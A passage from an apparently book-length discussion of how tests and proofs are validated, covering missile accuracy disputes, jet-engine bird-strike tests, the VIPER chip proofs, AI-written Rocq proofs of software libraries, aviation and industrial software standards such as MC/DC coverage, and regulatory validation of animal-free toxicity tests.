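No decisive evidence settled the argument. The government kept relying on the range results and deployed a new, more accurate missile, the MX, in 1986. Some people thought the dispute mattered less than the Cockburns believed. Gelb, a former State Department official whom they had interviewed, complained in a letter that they had distorted his views. He had argued that Soviet leaders would need to make a series of extremely difficult assumptions before a first strike, and that accuracy was a small part of one of them. On that view, the two sides could agree about deterrence without resolving the question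 of similarity.

MacKenzie noticed that the people most confident in the missile accuracy figures were those who supported the missile programmes and used the figures but did not produce them. The engineers who produced the figures knew their weaknesses, and people committed to rival weapons doubted them most. He called this pattern the "certainty trough", because uncertainty is lowest in the group between these two. It was a rough sketch based on his interviews, not a measured curve, but it gives a reason to ask the people who run a test about its limits as well as the people who use the results.

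### Birds in jet engines

Before regulators approve a new jet engine, its manufacturer must run it on a stand and fire dead birds into it from a gas-powered gun. In *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007), the sociologist John Downer describes how engineers disagreed about the number, weight, speed and condition of the birds.

Some of these choices involve a trade-off between reliability and validity. Real birds vary in build and density, so two laboratories may get different results from birds of the same weight. Gelatine dummies are nearly identical, but they have no bones or feathers, so standardising the test with them may make it less like a collision with a real bird.

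American and European regulators settled many of these points with engine manufacturers in the 1990s, using records of real bird strikes, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a revised rule in 2000. The rule sets bird weights according to the size of the engine's inlet. An engine that takes in one large bird only has to shut down without endangering the aircraft, but one that takes in several medium-sized birds must keep producing most of its thrust. Regulators knew that heavier birds existed, so in choosing the weights they were judging how severe the test needed to be, as well as how closely it resembled real bird strikes.

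In January 2009 an Airbus A320 leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport flew into a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The pilots landed on the Hudson River and everyone survived. The engine type had passed earlier versions of the bird-strike tests, which used either one four-pound bird or several birds of about a pound and a half, but Canada geese often weigh eight pounds or more.

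The accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board also found a less obvious difference in fan speed. The medium-bird test ran the engine at full take-off speed, which makes the fan blades hit the bird faster but also throws more of it outwards, away from the engine's core, where the fuel burns. During a climb the fan turns more slowly and more of the bird can enter the core. The test was therefore less demanding on the core, the part that failed over New York, than a bird strike during a climb. In its 2010 report the board recommended testing at a lower fan speed, and in 2023 the FAA added a test of core ingestion under climb conditions.

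Unlike the missile dispute, the engine dispute could be checked against real events, because birds regularly hit aircraft and investigators can take the engines apart afterwards. Regulators and manufacturers settled the argument by negotiation in 2000, but a later accident could still show that they had overlooked an important difference between the tests and real bird strikes.

### Proof and its readers

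De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that even trust in a mathematical proof depends on people's judgement, although a proof covers every case and a test only a sample. They described a social process in which mathematicians come to trust a theorem as colleagues read the proof, retell it, look for mistakes and use the theorem in their own work. A proof that a program is correct gets no such attention, they argued, because it is long and tedious and hardly anyone wants to read it. Real programs also change constantly, and their specifications can be as complicated as the code. De Millo and colleagues concluded that program proofs would never play the role in software that proofs play in mathematics.

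The argument reached people who had to decide what to buy or build. Pomerantz, a computing manager at a services company in Philadelphia, wrote to thank the journal for the article. He found it useful because it explained why he should not look for formal proofs of his firm's programs. He based that decision on an argument about how people read proofs, without any trial of whether verified programs failed less often.

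The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in the same journal. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport says the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He thinks it offered a false choice between engineers who ignored verification and naive enthusiasts who expected everything from it, though he concedes there were quite a few such enthusiasts.

The social process can also fail. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map until Percy Heawood found a gap in it 11 years later. If software can check each step of a proof, however tedious, the lack of human readers matters less, provided that people trust the checker and agree on what the proof is about.

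### What was proved about VIPER

The second condition caused trouble in the late 1980s over a microprocessor called VIPER. A British Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern designed it for safety-critical uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control, and kept the design simple so that mathematicians could reason about it.

The designers described VIPER at several levels. The top-level specification stated how each instruction should change the contents of the chip's memory and registers. The next level, the *major state* model, broke each instruction into a sequence of events. The *block model* below it showed units such as the arithmetic unit, and the lowest level showed the logic gates. A complete proof would have shown that each level correctly implemented the one above.

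The designers Cullyer and Pygott wrote in *Application of formal methods to the VIPER microprocessor* (1987) that they had used formal methods to prove that the gate-level design conformed to the top-level specification. The press made stronger claims, describing VIPER as "failsafe" and "the mathematically perfect chip" in headlines and reports that MacKenzie collects in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

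Avra Cohn, who had done the proofs at Cambridge under contract, publicly set out the limits of what she had proved in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*. She reports a full proof only for the major state model. That proof did not examine the chip's arithmetic, because the same unevaluated expression stood for the arithmetic unit at both levels. For the block model, she had worked out what each instruction did, in several million steps of inference, but had not finished comparing the results with the top level. To her knowledge, nobody had formally proved anything at or near the gate level, though one of the designers had checked the gates by a simulation method called "intelligent exhaustion".

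Cohn also described limits that would have applied even to a finished proof. The top-level specification left out what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof against it could show that resetting worked. She found minor errors in the top-level specification and the major state model, although the manufactured chips did not seem to contain them. She received part of the block model as a diagram and swapped the names of two lines when she translated it into logic. She then deduced plausible results from the flawed version, and later found the mistake only through an unsystematic inspection.

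Cohn's general point was that people can only prove that one description matches another, and Littlewood and Strigini said the same about software. Deciding whether the descriptions match the physical chip and the designers' intentions takes a similarity judgement, like the one about Arctic and Pacific flights. Cohn still supported verification, but she guessed that this kind of abstract correctness contributed relatively little to the reliability of real systems.

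The dispute also led a businessman whose firm had licensed the technology to sue the Ministry of Defence, after sales fell far short of his hopes. According to MacKenzie, the firm collapsed before a court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. MacKenzie's later history, *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), treats that question as the centre of the dispute. To Cohn and her colleagues, a proof was a chain of formal inferences in an explicit logic. The claim about the gates was defensible only in a looser sense of proof that included other rigorous checks.

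### AI-written proofs

Cohn had hoped that one laboratory could check another's proofs by machine, since checking a proof is generally much easier than constructing one. Proof checkers now do this routinely, and AI has sharply reduced the effort of constructing proofs. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved properties of 123 widely used open-source software libraries in a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts this with the years of expert effort that such work used to need.

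Anthropic and Theorem started with existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned the expected outcomes of these tests into mathematical statements, and Claude wrote proofs of them. The kernel of a proof checker called Rocq, the small core program that accepts or rejects each step, then checked the proofs. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq. De Millo and colleagues were right that no community of mathematicians would read such proofs, but Rocq makes most of that reading unnecessary.

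People still have to read the statement that Claude proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement is that the test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. It covers 239 entry points in a mathematical model of a single-threaded program running under Linux on a RISC-V processor. A library that always gave wrong answers could satisfy the statement as long as it exited properly. Most servers and phones use other processors, so their owners would need a further argument that the result carries over.

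Within those limits, the proofs give a much stronger guarantee than ordinary fuzz testing, which tries only a sample of inputs. The work also led Claude to patch real bugs. Anthropic published some of the proofs, the components that users have to trust, and the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove, and invited others to verify them. Outsiders can therefore debate what the proofs cover and what they assume, which was difficult with VIPER's advertisements and impossible with secret missile data.

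Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a firm that sells verification services, which benefits if the hard part needs experts, but Cohn reached much the same view from her own errors. The need for verification may also grow. Gavran (2026) observes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that programmers understand less of the code when AI agents write it, so they need other ways to make sure it is correct.

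### How far evidence constrains agreement

If every test depends on judgements of similarity, one could conclude that expert consensus is only social, and that experts would have agreed on something else if different people had been more persuasive. The economist Deirdre McCloskey praised Collins's *Changing Order* for showing that there is no standard outside society by which to judge a replication. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, similarly summarises Collins as holding that an agreement essentially external to the experiment breaks the experimenter's regress. Zuppone, in a doctoral thesis, rereads Collins's own case studies and argues that scientific reasons can explain how the disputes in them ended.

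The cases better fit a weaker reading, in which experts must use judgement but evidence can make some judgements very hard to defend. Weber could have rejected the calibration pulses, but he would still have had to explain why recordings made hours apart shared signals. Regulators could agree that full fan speed was the most severe condition, but their agreement could not make it true. Cohn's models contained errors that nobody had intended.

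Sociologists can accept all of this. MacKenzie, who belongs to a tradition that explains true and false beliefs in the same way, writes that machines are real objects that can surprise everyone involved with them. He thinks the physical world influences what people believe but does not by itself determine how they describe it. His example is the American Patriot missile, used against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Its defenders and critics argued about the same events but drew radically different conclusions about how well it had worked.

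Gravitational-wave physicists later found a way to tighten the constraint. In September 2010, a few members of the teams running the LIGO and Virgo detectors secretly added a false signal to the data. Their colleagues, who knew only that this might happen, found the signal, spent months analysing it and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was fake. The exercise was a blind test of the whole method, including the people who carried it out. The false signal was still based on a calculation of what a real wave would look like, so experts still had to judge whether the two were similar enough. But if the scientists had missed the signal, they could not easily have explained the failure by saying there were no waves to detect.

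Of these disputes, the one about missiles had the least evidence to constrain it. Only a nuclear attack would have shown whether test flights were similar to real ones, outsiders could not see the data, and people's confidence tended to depend on their position in the system. By contrast, investigators of the Hudson landing could send remains from inside the jet engines to the Smithsonian Institution, whose specialists identified them as Canada goose.

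## How committees choose methods for safety-critical software

An engineer seeking approval for an aircraft or a chemical plant can't wait years for experts to agree on which checks to carry out. For safety-critical software, the checks usually come from a consensus standard, a document that a committee agrees on under set rules. Two of the most influential are IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and DO-178C, for airborne software. Their committees had little measured evidence to go on, and they reached different conclusions on some important points.

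### From proposal to accepted practice

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) shares its procedural rules with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and their joint committee on AI follows them too. The members of both organisations are national bodies, one for each country. A new standard normally goes through these steps:

1. A national body or an existing committee proposes the standard. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote must approve, and at least four or five countries must promise to send experts.
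2. A working group of those experts writes a draft. They typically come from manufacturers, consultancies, test laboratories, universities and regulators.
3. The committee circulates the draft, national bodies send comments, and the committee responds to them. It may repeat this until its leaders judge that there is consensus.
4. The national bodies vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members voting approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 20 participating members vote, 15 to 5 passes but 14 to 6 fails.
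5. After corrections, and sometimes a final vote, the organisation publishes the standard. The committee reviews it at least every five years.

Under these rules, consensus means general agreement in which no important interest group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. The committee must also try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not need unanimity. A technique can therefore enter a standard without any test of whether it works, as long as no important group keeps objecting to it.

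RTCA, an American non-profit whose committees bring together manufacturers, suppliers and regulators, developed the DO-178C standard jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. According to *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014), the previous version, DO-178B, reflected the consensus of the avionics software community in 1992.

A regulator then has to decide whether to accept the result. The FAA recognised DO-178B in an advisory circular in January 1993, a month after publication. Such a circular makes the standard one acceptable means of compliance. A developer may propose another method but must persuade the FAA that it is good enough. Few have wanted to take that risk, and Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes DO-178B as developers' primary means of obtaining approval.

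### IEC 61508's tables of techniques

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A system that operates continuously at SIL 1 should fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, and one at SIL 4 less than once in 100 million hours. For each level, tables mark techniques as highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), not recommended (NR), or having no recommendation for or against them (–). The entries below, on who should validate the software, come from a 1996 draft that appears in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards* by Fenton and Neil (1998).

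| Who validates the software | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | HR | HR* | NR | NR |
| Independent department | – | HR* | HR* | NR |
| Independent organisation | – | – | HR* | HR |

*The choice between the two starred options depends on factors such as the design's complexity and novelty.

A developer can depart from a recommendation but must record the reasons and justify them to the assessor. Fenton and Neil point out that each entry is an implicit prediction. Recommending an outside organisation at SIL 4 makes sense only if using one makes the software more likely to reach SIL 4, but the standard does not give the size of the effect. The assessor has to combine many such entries into one judgement without guidance.

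Some entries are also vague. The standard highly recommends "formal methods" (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software) at SIL 4. In *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, Ladkin (2011) imagines a company that asks a summer intern to prove that its design meets its requirements. The company has used a formal method, but the intern may have misread the requirements or checked a different design from the one in the product. Ladkin lists 26 more specific tasks that the standard could name instead. He suggests that IEC 61508 could be a triumph of consensus-building in a fractious field, or a lesson in what happens when people who agree on little write a standard by consensus.

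### DO-178C's coverage requirement

DO-178C has five software levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Developers write tests from the software's requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A also requires *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC).

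*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains why DO-178B's drafters introduced these measures. Tests based on requirements may never run code that no requirement describes, and that code could do something unexpected in flight. When the measurements show a gap in testing, the team has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

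A *condition* is a basic true-or-false statement, and a *decision* is an expression made from one or more conditions. MC/DC requires tests to make each condition and each decision true at least once and false at least once. For each condition, the tests must also show that changing that condition alone can change the decision's outcome.

Suppose an airliner's ground spoilers, the panels that reduce lift after landing, should extend if the aircraft is on the ground (A) and either the pilot pulls a lever (B) or an automatic system requests them (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)", and four tests are enough.

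| Test | A: on the ground | B: lever pulled | C: automatic request | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair, so A, B and C each affect it.

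Trying every combination of *n* separate conditions takes 2^*n* tests, but MC/DC usually needs about *n* + 1. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs about 37 tests, while trying every combination takes 69 billion, or about 22 years at 100 tests a second. Of about 20,000 logical expressions in five airborne systems, only two had 36 or more conditions, and four-fifths had one.

Using fewer tests can leave a dangerous fault undetected. If a programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", all four tests still give the expected results, as Hayhurst and Veerhusen show for this pair of expressions. The spoilers would then extend in mid-air whenever the automatic system requested them. Changing test 2 so that the aircraft is airborne with only an automatic request would expose the mistake. Both sets of tests achieve 100% MC/DC, although only the new one finds the fault.

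### Whether MC/DC finds faults

DO-178B required MC/DC from December 1992. Nearly two years later, Chilenski and Miller (1994) described and analysed the technique in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*. They worked for Boeing and Rockwell, which build aircraft and avionics, and had designed MC/DC to give confidence comparable to exhaustive testing with far fewer tests.

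How close it comes depends on which mistakes programmers make. Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage*, modelled a mistake as any wrong logical function. Three conditions have eight combinations of values and so allow 2^8, or 256, functions, of which 255 are wrong. Four tests miss a wrong function if it gives the right answers on all four combinations tested, as 2^4 − 1, or 15, functions do. If every wrong function were equally likely, four tests would catch 94% of them, and the two tests that are enough for level B would catch 75%.

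MC/DC does well in this calculation, but so would any four different tests. Real mistakes are also not random, and the misplaced bracket is one of the 15 that the tests miss. Chilenski also injected faults into expressions and found that MC/DC could detect some types of error but not all. He did not settle whether the errors found justify the cost, because he thought the main purpose of coverage was to reveal weaknesses in how a team develops and tests software.

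Many developers doubted that modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) was worth the money. In a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry, 74% of respondents called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Companies rarely published their test results, so Dupuy and Leveson tried the technique on about 6,000 lines of code that controlled a scientific satellite's orientation, and reported the results in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite* (2000). They first tested the software against its specification, then added tests until they achieved MC/DC.

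The extra work exposed important errors. Programmers had changed how the software recorded whether the solar panels were open, but some of the code still used the old format, so it used the wrong figures for the satellite's mass distribution when the panels were open. The effect was too small to notice in the earlier simulations. Another error would have crashed the program while handling a faulty magnetometer reading.

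Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson did not compare this with spending the same time on more ordinary tests, so the study shows that MC/DC can find errors that other tests miss, but not that it is the best use of a tester's time. They also stressed that it was a single case. Only 11% of the decisions in the code combined several conditions, so MC/DC was not much harder to achieve than level B coverage.

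Later experiments revealed a more serious weakness. A programmer can split "A and (B or C)" into two lines, first calculating "B or C" and then combining the result with A. The program behaves identically, but testers can now cover the first line while the aircraft is in the air, when the spoilers stay retracted regardless of B and C. If the programmer had wrongly written "B and C", those tests might not reveal the mistake.

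*The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2016) measured this effect on four real avionics systems by planting hundreds to thousands of faults. Achieving MC/DC took about 2 to 17 times as many tests on versions with complex expressions as on versions that split them into simpler ones, but those tests found up to 46 times as many faults. Tests that fully covered the split versions achieved only 13% to 68% coverage on the complex ones. A company can therefore save money by splitting its expressions and still report full coverage. Gay and colleagues recommend measuring coverage on the complex version. *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Whalen, Gay and colleagues, 2013) had found that effectiveness also depends on which variables testers monitor, since a test can run faulty code without the error reaching any of those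 variables.

Experts had not fully agreed on what MC/DC meant, either. Chilenski found that certification projects had used several interpretations. The most lenient lets a tester change other conditions at the same time if they cannot affect the outcome. This reduces the minimum number of tests for *N* conditions from *N* + 1 to 2√*N*, rounded up, according to *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025). For 36 conditions, that is 12 tests instead of 37. Chilenski recommended this form because it detected nearly as many errors in his analyses as stricter forms did.

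People have also disagreed about what counts as a decision. Dupuy and Leveson counted only expressions that control which code runs next. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) explains that certification authorities had in mind a broader definition that includes logical expressions whose results the program merely stores.

The technique has spread despite these doubts. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends it at SIL 4, and Kandl and Chandrashekar (2014) note in *Reasonability of MC/DC for safety-relevant software implemented in programming languages* that the car industry's ISO 26262 does the same at its highest level.

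### Proof in place of tests

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative. In 2011, RTCA published DO-178C with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. Coverage measurements don't apply to code that a team has proved correct without running it, so the team must show in other ways that its requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing unintended. It must also justify the method and its assumptions, and still run some tests on the real hardware.

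Evidence that proof finds more errors than other methods is harder to obtain. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports a blind trial at the University of Warwick in which an organiser planted 48 errors in designs for car software. Human reviewers, an existing commercial tool and a formal tool made by Tudor's company all found every one. The formal tool also found an error nobody had planted, and Daniels and Tudor report time savings of 60% to 80%. Because all three methods found every planted error, the trial is better evidence about speed than about which method misses the fewest errors.

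### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers have long protected hardware by duplicating it, and by the 1970s some were proposing to do the same for software by running separately written versions of a program and using the majority result. If each of three versions failed once in 1,000 runs, and the failures were independent, at least two would fail on the same run about three times in a million runs.

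John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption of independence in 1986 with 27 programs. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote the programs from one specification for a system that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million inputs.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two inputs. Some students had made similar mistakes, and some inputs were difficult for everyone. An error in the shared specification would also have affected every version, but the experiment could not reveal this weakness.

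Supporters of the approach criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that the claims for multiple versions remained "unproven hypotheses" and that relying on them where lives were at stake raised ethical questions. But when the software researcher Les Hatton reanalysed the results in 1997, he found that a majority vote among three versions was on average five to nine times more reliable than a single version. The experiment discredited the practice of multiplying failure probabilities, but it left open whether writing several versions is better than spending the same money on one.

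Littlewood and Rushby later found a safer way to claim credit for a second version, which Ladkin explains. One channel does the complicated work, and the other is so simple that it may contain no faults at all. An engineer multiplies the chance that the first channel fails by the chance that the second is imperfect, which does not require assuming that their failures are independent. In Ladkin's example both figures are one in 1,000, and there is a one in 100,000 chance that something defeats both channels. The total is

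0.00001 + (0.99999 × 0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a third channel would hardly help unless it avoided that cause.

Regulators still disagree about the use of multiple, separately written versions of software. Daniels and Tudor report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told a meeting that it would not accept a good development process as the only protection against a total loss of flight controls. EASA does not require separately written software, but Daniels and Tudor say the agency promotes it. They trace EASA's position to a draft that it never formally issued, which relied on a withdrawn paper by certification authorities. Daniels and Tudor read the three studies cited in that paper as not supporting its conclusion. In 2022, EASA and the FAA were still trying to reconcile their views.

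### Credit for past service

The two standards also differ on whether a long record without failures shows that software is reliable. An annex to IEC 61508, which is guidance rather than a requirement, gives the amount of experience needed to claim each level for existing software. For continuous operation, a claim at 95% confidence needs from 3 million failure-free hours at SIL 1 to 3 billion at SIL 4, in line with the 3/*n* rule. DO-178C's drafters lacked confidence in the available methods of predicting software reliability. An applicant may ask for some credit for service history, but cannot convert a software level into a failure rate.

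Daniels and Tudor support the aviation committee. They argue that because software stores information, it often violates the statistical assumption that a program has the same chance of failing on each run. For example, a program might count its runs and fail when the counter passes its limit of 65,535. After 65,535 successful runs, the 3/*n* rule would put the chance of failure below about 1 in 22,000, but the next run is certain to fail. Similarly, a program that mishandles leap days could start on 1 March 2016 and run for 35,040 hours without trouble before failing on 29 February 2020.

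Ladkin and Littlewood reply that although a program always fails in the same circumstances, nobody knows when those will arise, so its failures can be treated as random. In a mailing-list post, *Standards and Reform* (Ladkin, 2015), Ladkin says there is considerable evidence that the model works at less extreme levels of reliability.

The two camps agree more than a reader of the standards would expect. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs. Ladkin thinks the annex's conditions make the annex almost unusable for most software, because the program and its working conditions must stay exactly the same and someone must notice every failure. Both sides accept that service history cannot demonstrate the extreme reliability that airliners need. They still disagree about how often ordinary software behaves enough like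 the model. Researchers could study this by comparing predictions with later failures.

### Critics and defenders of the standards

Fenton and Neil considered more than 250 software standards and found no evidence that any was effective by their criteria. They were more troubled that most were written in a way that made their effectiveness impossible to assess. They liked to compare software standards with the British safety standard for pushchairs, which has 28 requirements. All 28 concern the pushchair itself and can be checked objectively, and 11 of them specify tests of how it performs. A British military standard for safety-critical software had 115 requirements, of which 88 concerned the development process and none specified how safely or reliably the finished software must behave.

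Fenton and Neil also cited a requirement in the draft of IEC 61508 that code be "readable, understandable, and testable". A committee could make this easier to check by requiring a certain proportion of comments, but a program could meet that rule and still be unreadable. They therefore wanted committees to divide standards into smaller parts and measure whether closer conformance to each part brought greater benefits. They conceded that pushchairs are easier to standardise than software, because engineers understand pushchairs well and much software is new.

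Graydon and Kelly (2013) argue in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* that ordinary committee review is unlikely to find these weaknesses. Reviewers can judge whether a standard meant to make products compatible is clear and whether companies will adopt it, but a safety standard also has to justify the conclusion that a conforming product is safe enough. Graydon and Kelly rewrote an international security standard, the Common Criteria, as an explicit argument and looked for gaps. They found 121 issues with using the standard to conclude that software is secure enough, even though experts had already reviewed and revised the standard several times.

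Ladkin complains that small cliques write many standards, sometimes without the necessary expertise. Committees keep drafts confidential because their members include commercial rivals. This makes outside peer review difficult, although he thinks standards about methods rarely contain trade secrets. He served on an IEC committee on methods for finding the root causes of failures, and says no one else there had used such methods to analyse accidents. He asked roughly six leading specialists for two pages each, but only two replied and neither sent what he needed. He eventually resigned. This is one participant's account, but it suggests opening a committee to outsiders achieves little if they are too busy to contribute.

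Ladkin nevertheless rejects limiting standards to procedures that have been tested empirically. He argues that committees would then have to remove risk analysis, because he knows of no comparison between systems developed with and without it. Practitioners can have good reasons for a habit that nobody has studied. Rushby, quoted by Daniels, defends DO-178B in a similar way. He thinks the standard probably works because its requirements rest on experience and people apply them conscientiously, though safety culture and caution may also play a part. Written requirements also give certifiers the leverage that participants in the Newcastle workshop discussed.

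The strongest evidence for the aviation standard is its safety record. Daniels and Tudor wrote in 2022 that no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to meet its requirements. Their claim excludes accidents in which the requirements were wrong. In 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw after its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late. The software was waiting, as its requirements specified, for both main landing gear legs to register the aircraft's weight. MC/DC could have confirmed that the program followed this rule, but not that the rule was safe.

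It is also unclear from the record which parts of the standard matter. Daniels cites Andy German's analysis of military transport aircraft software, which found no significant difference between levels A and B in the rate of anomalies that automated code analysis detected. MC/DC is one of the main requirements that level A adds, but automated code analysis does not look for every kind of error that MC/DC might catch. Daniels proposed having one team verify an existing open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to level D. A second team would verify it to level C and then do the extra work for levels B and A, counting the defects found and the effort spent at each stage. He worried that companies looking for savings might otherwise drop a requirement without knowing that it was preventing accidents.

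## How regulators validate new toxicity tests

Chemical regulators have set out in unusual detail what a proposed test must go through before they accept its results. They did so largely because many people want to reduce animal testing. Companies have long used rats, rabbits and guinea pigs to find out whether a pesticide or a skin cream ingredient is harmful, so anyone who proposes a substitute has to show that it protects people at least as well. Toxicologists call the substitutes *new approach methodologies*, which include tests on human cells, chemical reactions in a test tube and computer models.

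### Who runs the process

In the United States, 17 federal agencies belong to the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM), which dates from 1997. The committee arranges expert reviews of other people's evidence and makes recommendations, and each agency decides for itself whether to follow them. It has no laboratories and neither develops tests nor runs validation studies, as Birnbaum and Stokes (2010) explain in *ICCVAM*. Its European counterpart, EURL ECVAM, is part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and does organise validation studies.

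The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, publishes test guidelines, which are detailed instructions for accepted tests. Its members have agreed to accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed an OECD guideline and the OECD's rules on good laboratory practice. A company can therefore run a test once and submit the results in many countries. This *mutual acceptance of data* covers only the test results, so regulators can still reach different decisions about the same chemical.

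The criteria for validation come from OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), usually called Guidance Document 34. Experts agreed on its principles at a workshop in Solna, Sweden, in 1996, but took nine more years to finish it. A validated test must be reliable and relevant. *Relevance* means how well the test measures or predicts the effect of interest and whether it is useful for a defined purpose, so the term covers validity and much of efficacy.

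### How a mouse test won acceptance

Some chemicals sensitise the skin, which means they prime the immune system so that later contact causes a rash. Toxicologists used to test for this by repeatedly exposing guinea pigs to a chemical and judging by eye how red their skin became. In 1989 researchers introduced the *local lymph node assay*, which uses mice and needs only the priming stage. A technician applies the chemical to the mice's ears and uses a radioactive label to measure how much the immune cells in the nearby lymph nodes multiply. If the reading is at least three times that of untreated mice, the chemical counts as a sensitiser.

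This was the first test that ICCVAM reviewed, and the OECD guidance uses it as an example.

| Stage | What the guidance asks for | What happened with the mouse test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A scientific need and a regulatory use | Finding skin sensitisers without guinea pigs |
| Protocol | Detailed public instructions, including how to interpret results | A threefold rise counts as positive |
| Round-robin trial | Often three or four laboratories, with chemicals under code | Three studies, each with up to six chemicals in three to six laboratories |
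| Reference data | Comparison with the existing test and, if possible, with people | 209 chemicals tested, with guinea pig results for 126 and human data for 74 |
| Peer review | Independent experts with no stake in the outcome | 13 experts met in public in September 1998 |
| Regulatory acceptance | A decision by each authority | Three US agencies accepted the test in October 1999 |
| Test guideline | Agreement among OECD countries | Draft in November 2000, adoption in April 2002 |

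The whole process took 13 years from the first publication, including three and a half between the expert meeting and the OECD guideline.

Coding the chemicals serves the same purpose as hiding the cracks from pipe inspectors, but it creates a safety problem, because technicians need to know how to handle a spill. The guidance suggests giving laboratories the hazard information in sealed envelopes. At the end of the study, the laboratories return all the envelopes and explain in writing why they opened any.

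The guidance also advises organisers to choose chemicals whose status is, ideally, beyond dispute. This makes the results easier to score, but it tends to leave out borderline chemicals, which any test is more likely to get wrong. A test may therefore be more accurate in a trial than on the chemicals that companies later submit.

The mouse test agreed with the guinea pig tests on 86% of chemicals, and each was right 72% of the time when compared with human data. The experts therefore had no evidence that the mouse test predicted human allergies better, but it was no worse, used fewer animals and spared them much of the pain. They unanimously recommended it as a replacement, subject to some changes in procedure. Their recommendation fits the OECD's acceptance criteria, under which regulators consider whether a new test is at least as useful as existing ones. Regulators can therefore accept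 a test without deciding whether 72% accuracy is good enough.

Even after the mouse test was accepted, ICCVAM's working group still wanted guinea pig tests for metals and strong irritants. Each centre within the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made its own decision about the mouse test. The centre for veterinary medicine found the test acceptable but saw no need to add it to its guidelines.

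Of the 74 chemicals, 35 came from the kits that doctors use to diagnose skin allergies. Chemicals are in those kits because people react to them. The human data on these 35 could therefore show whether the mouse test missed sensitisers but not how often it raised false alarms, and this weakness became important later.

### Replacing the mice

In June 2021 the OECD adopted Guideline 497, *Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation*, which combines several methods that use no animals. In one approach, a laboratory runs three tests to check whether the chemical binds to protein fragments, whether it activates skin cells, and whether it activates cells like those that start an immune response. The laboratory then accepts the result that two of the three tests agree on.

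The guideline built on more than ten years of work by the chemical company BASF and the fragrance company Givaudan, according to CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *‘Important milestone’* (2021). The OECD stage took another three and a half years. OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) describes how an expert group spent part of that time deciding which older results it could trust as a reference.

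The group collected 2,277 results from patch tests on human volunteers, dating back to the 1950s. About 73% of the usable results did not show whether the chemical was a sensitiser, mainly because researchers had usually tested only one dose. The group could classify 66 of the 104 reference chemicals that had suitable human data, 55 as sensitisers and 11 as non-sensitisers. It then compared each method's results with those classifications.

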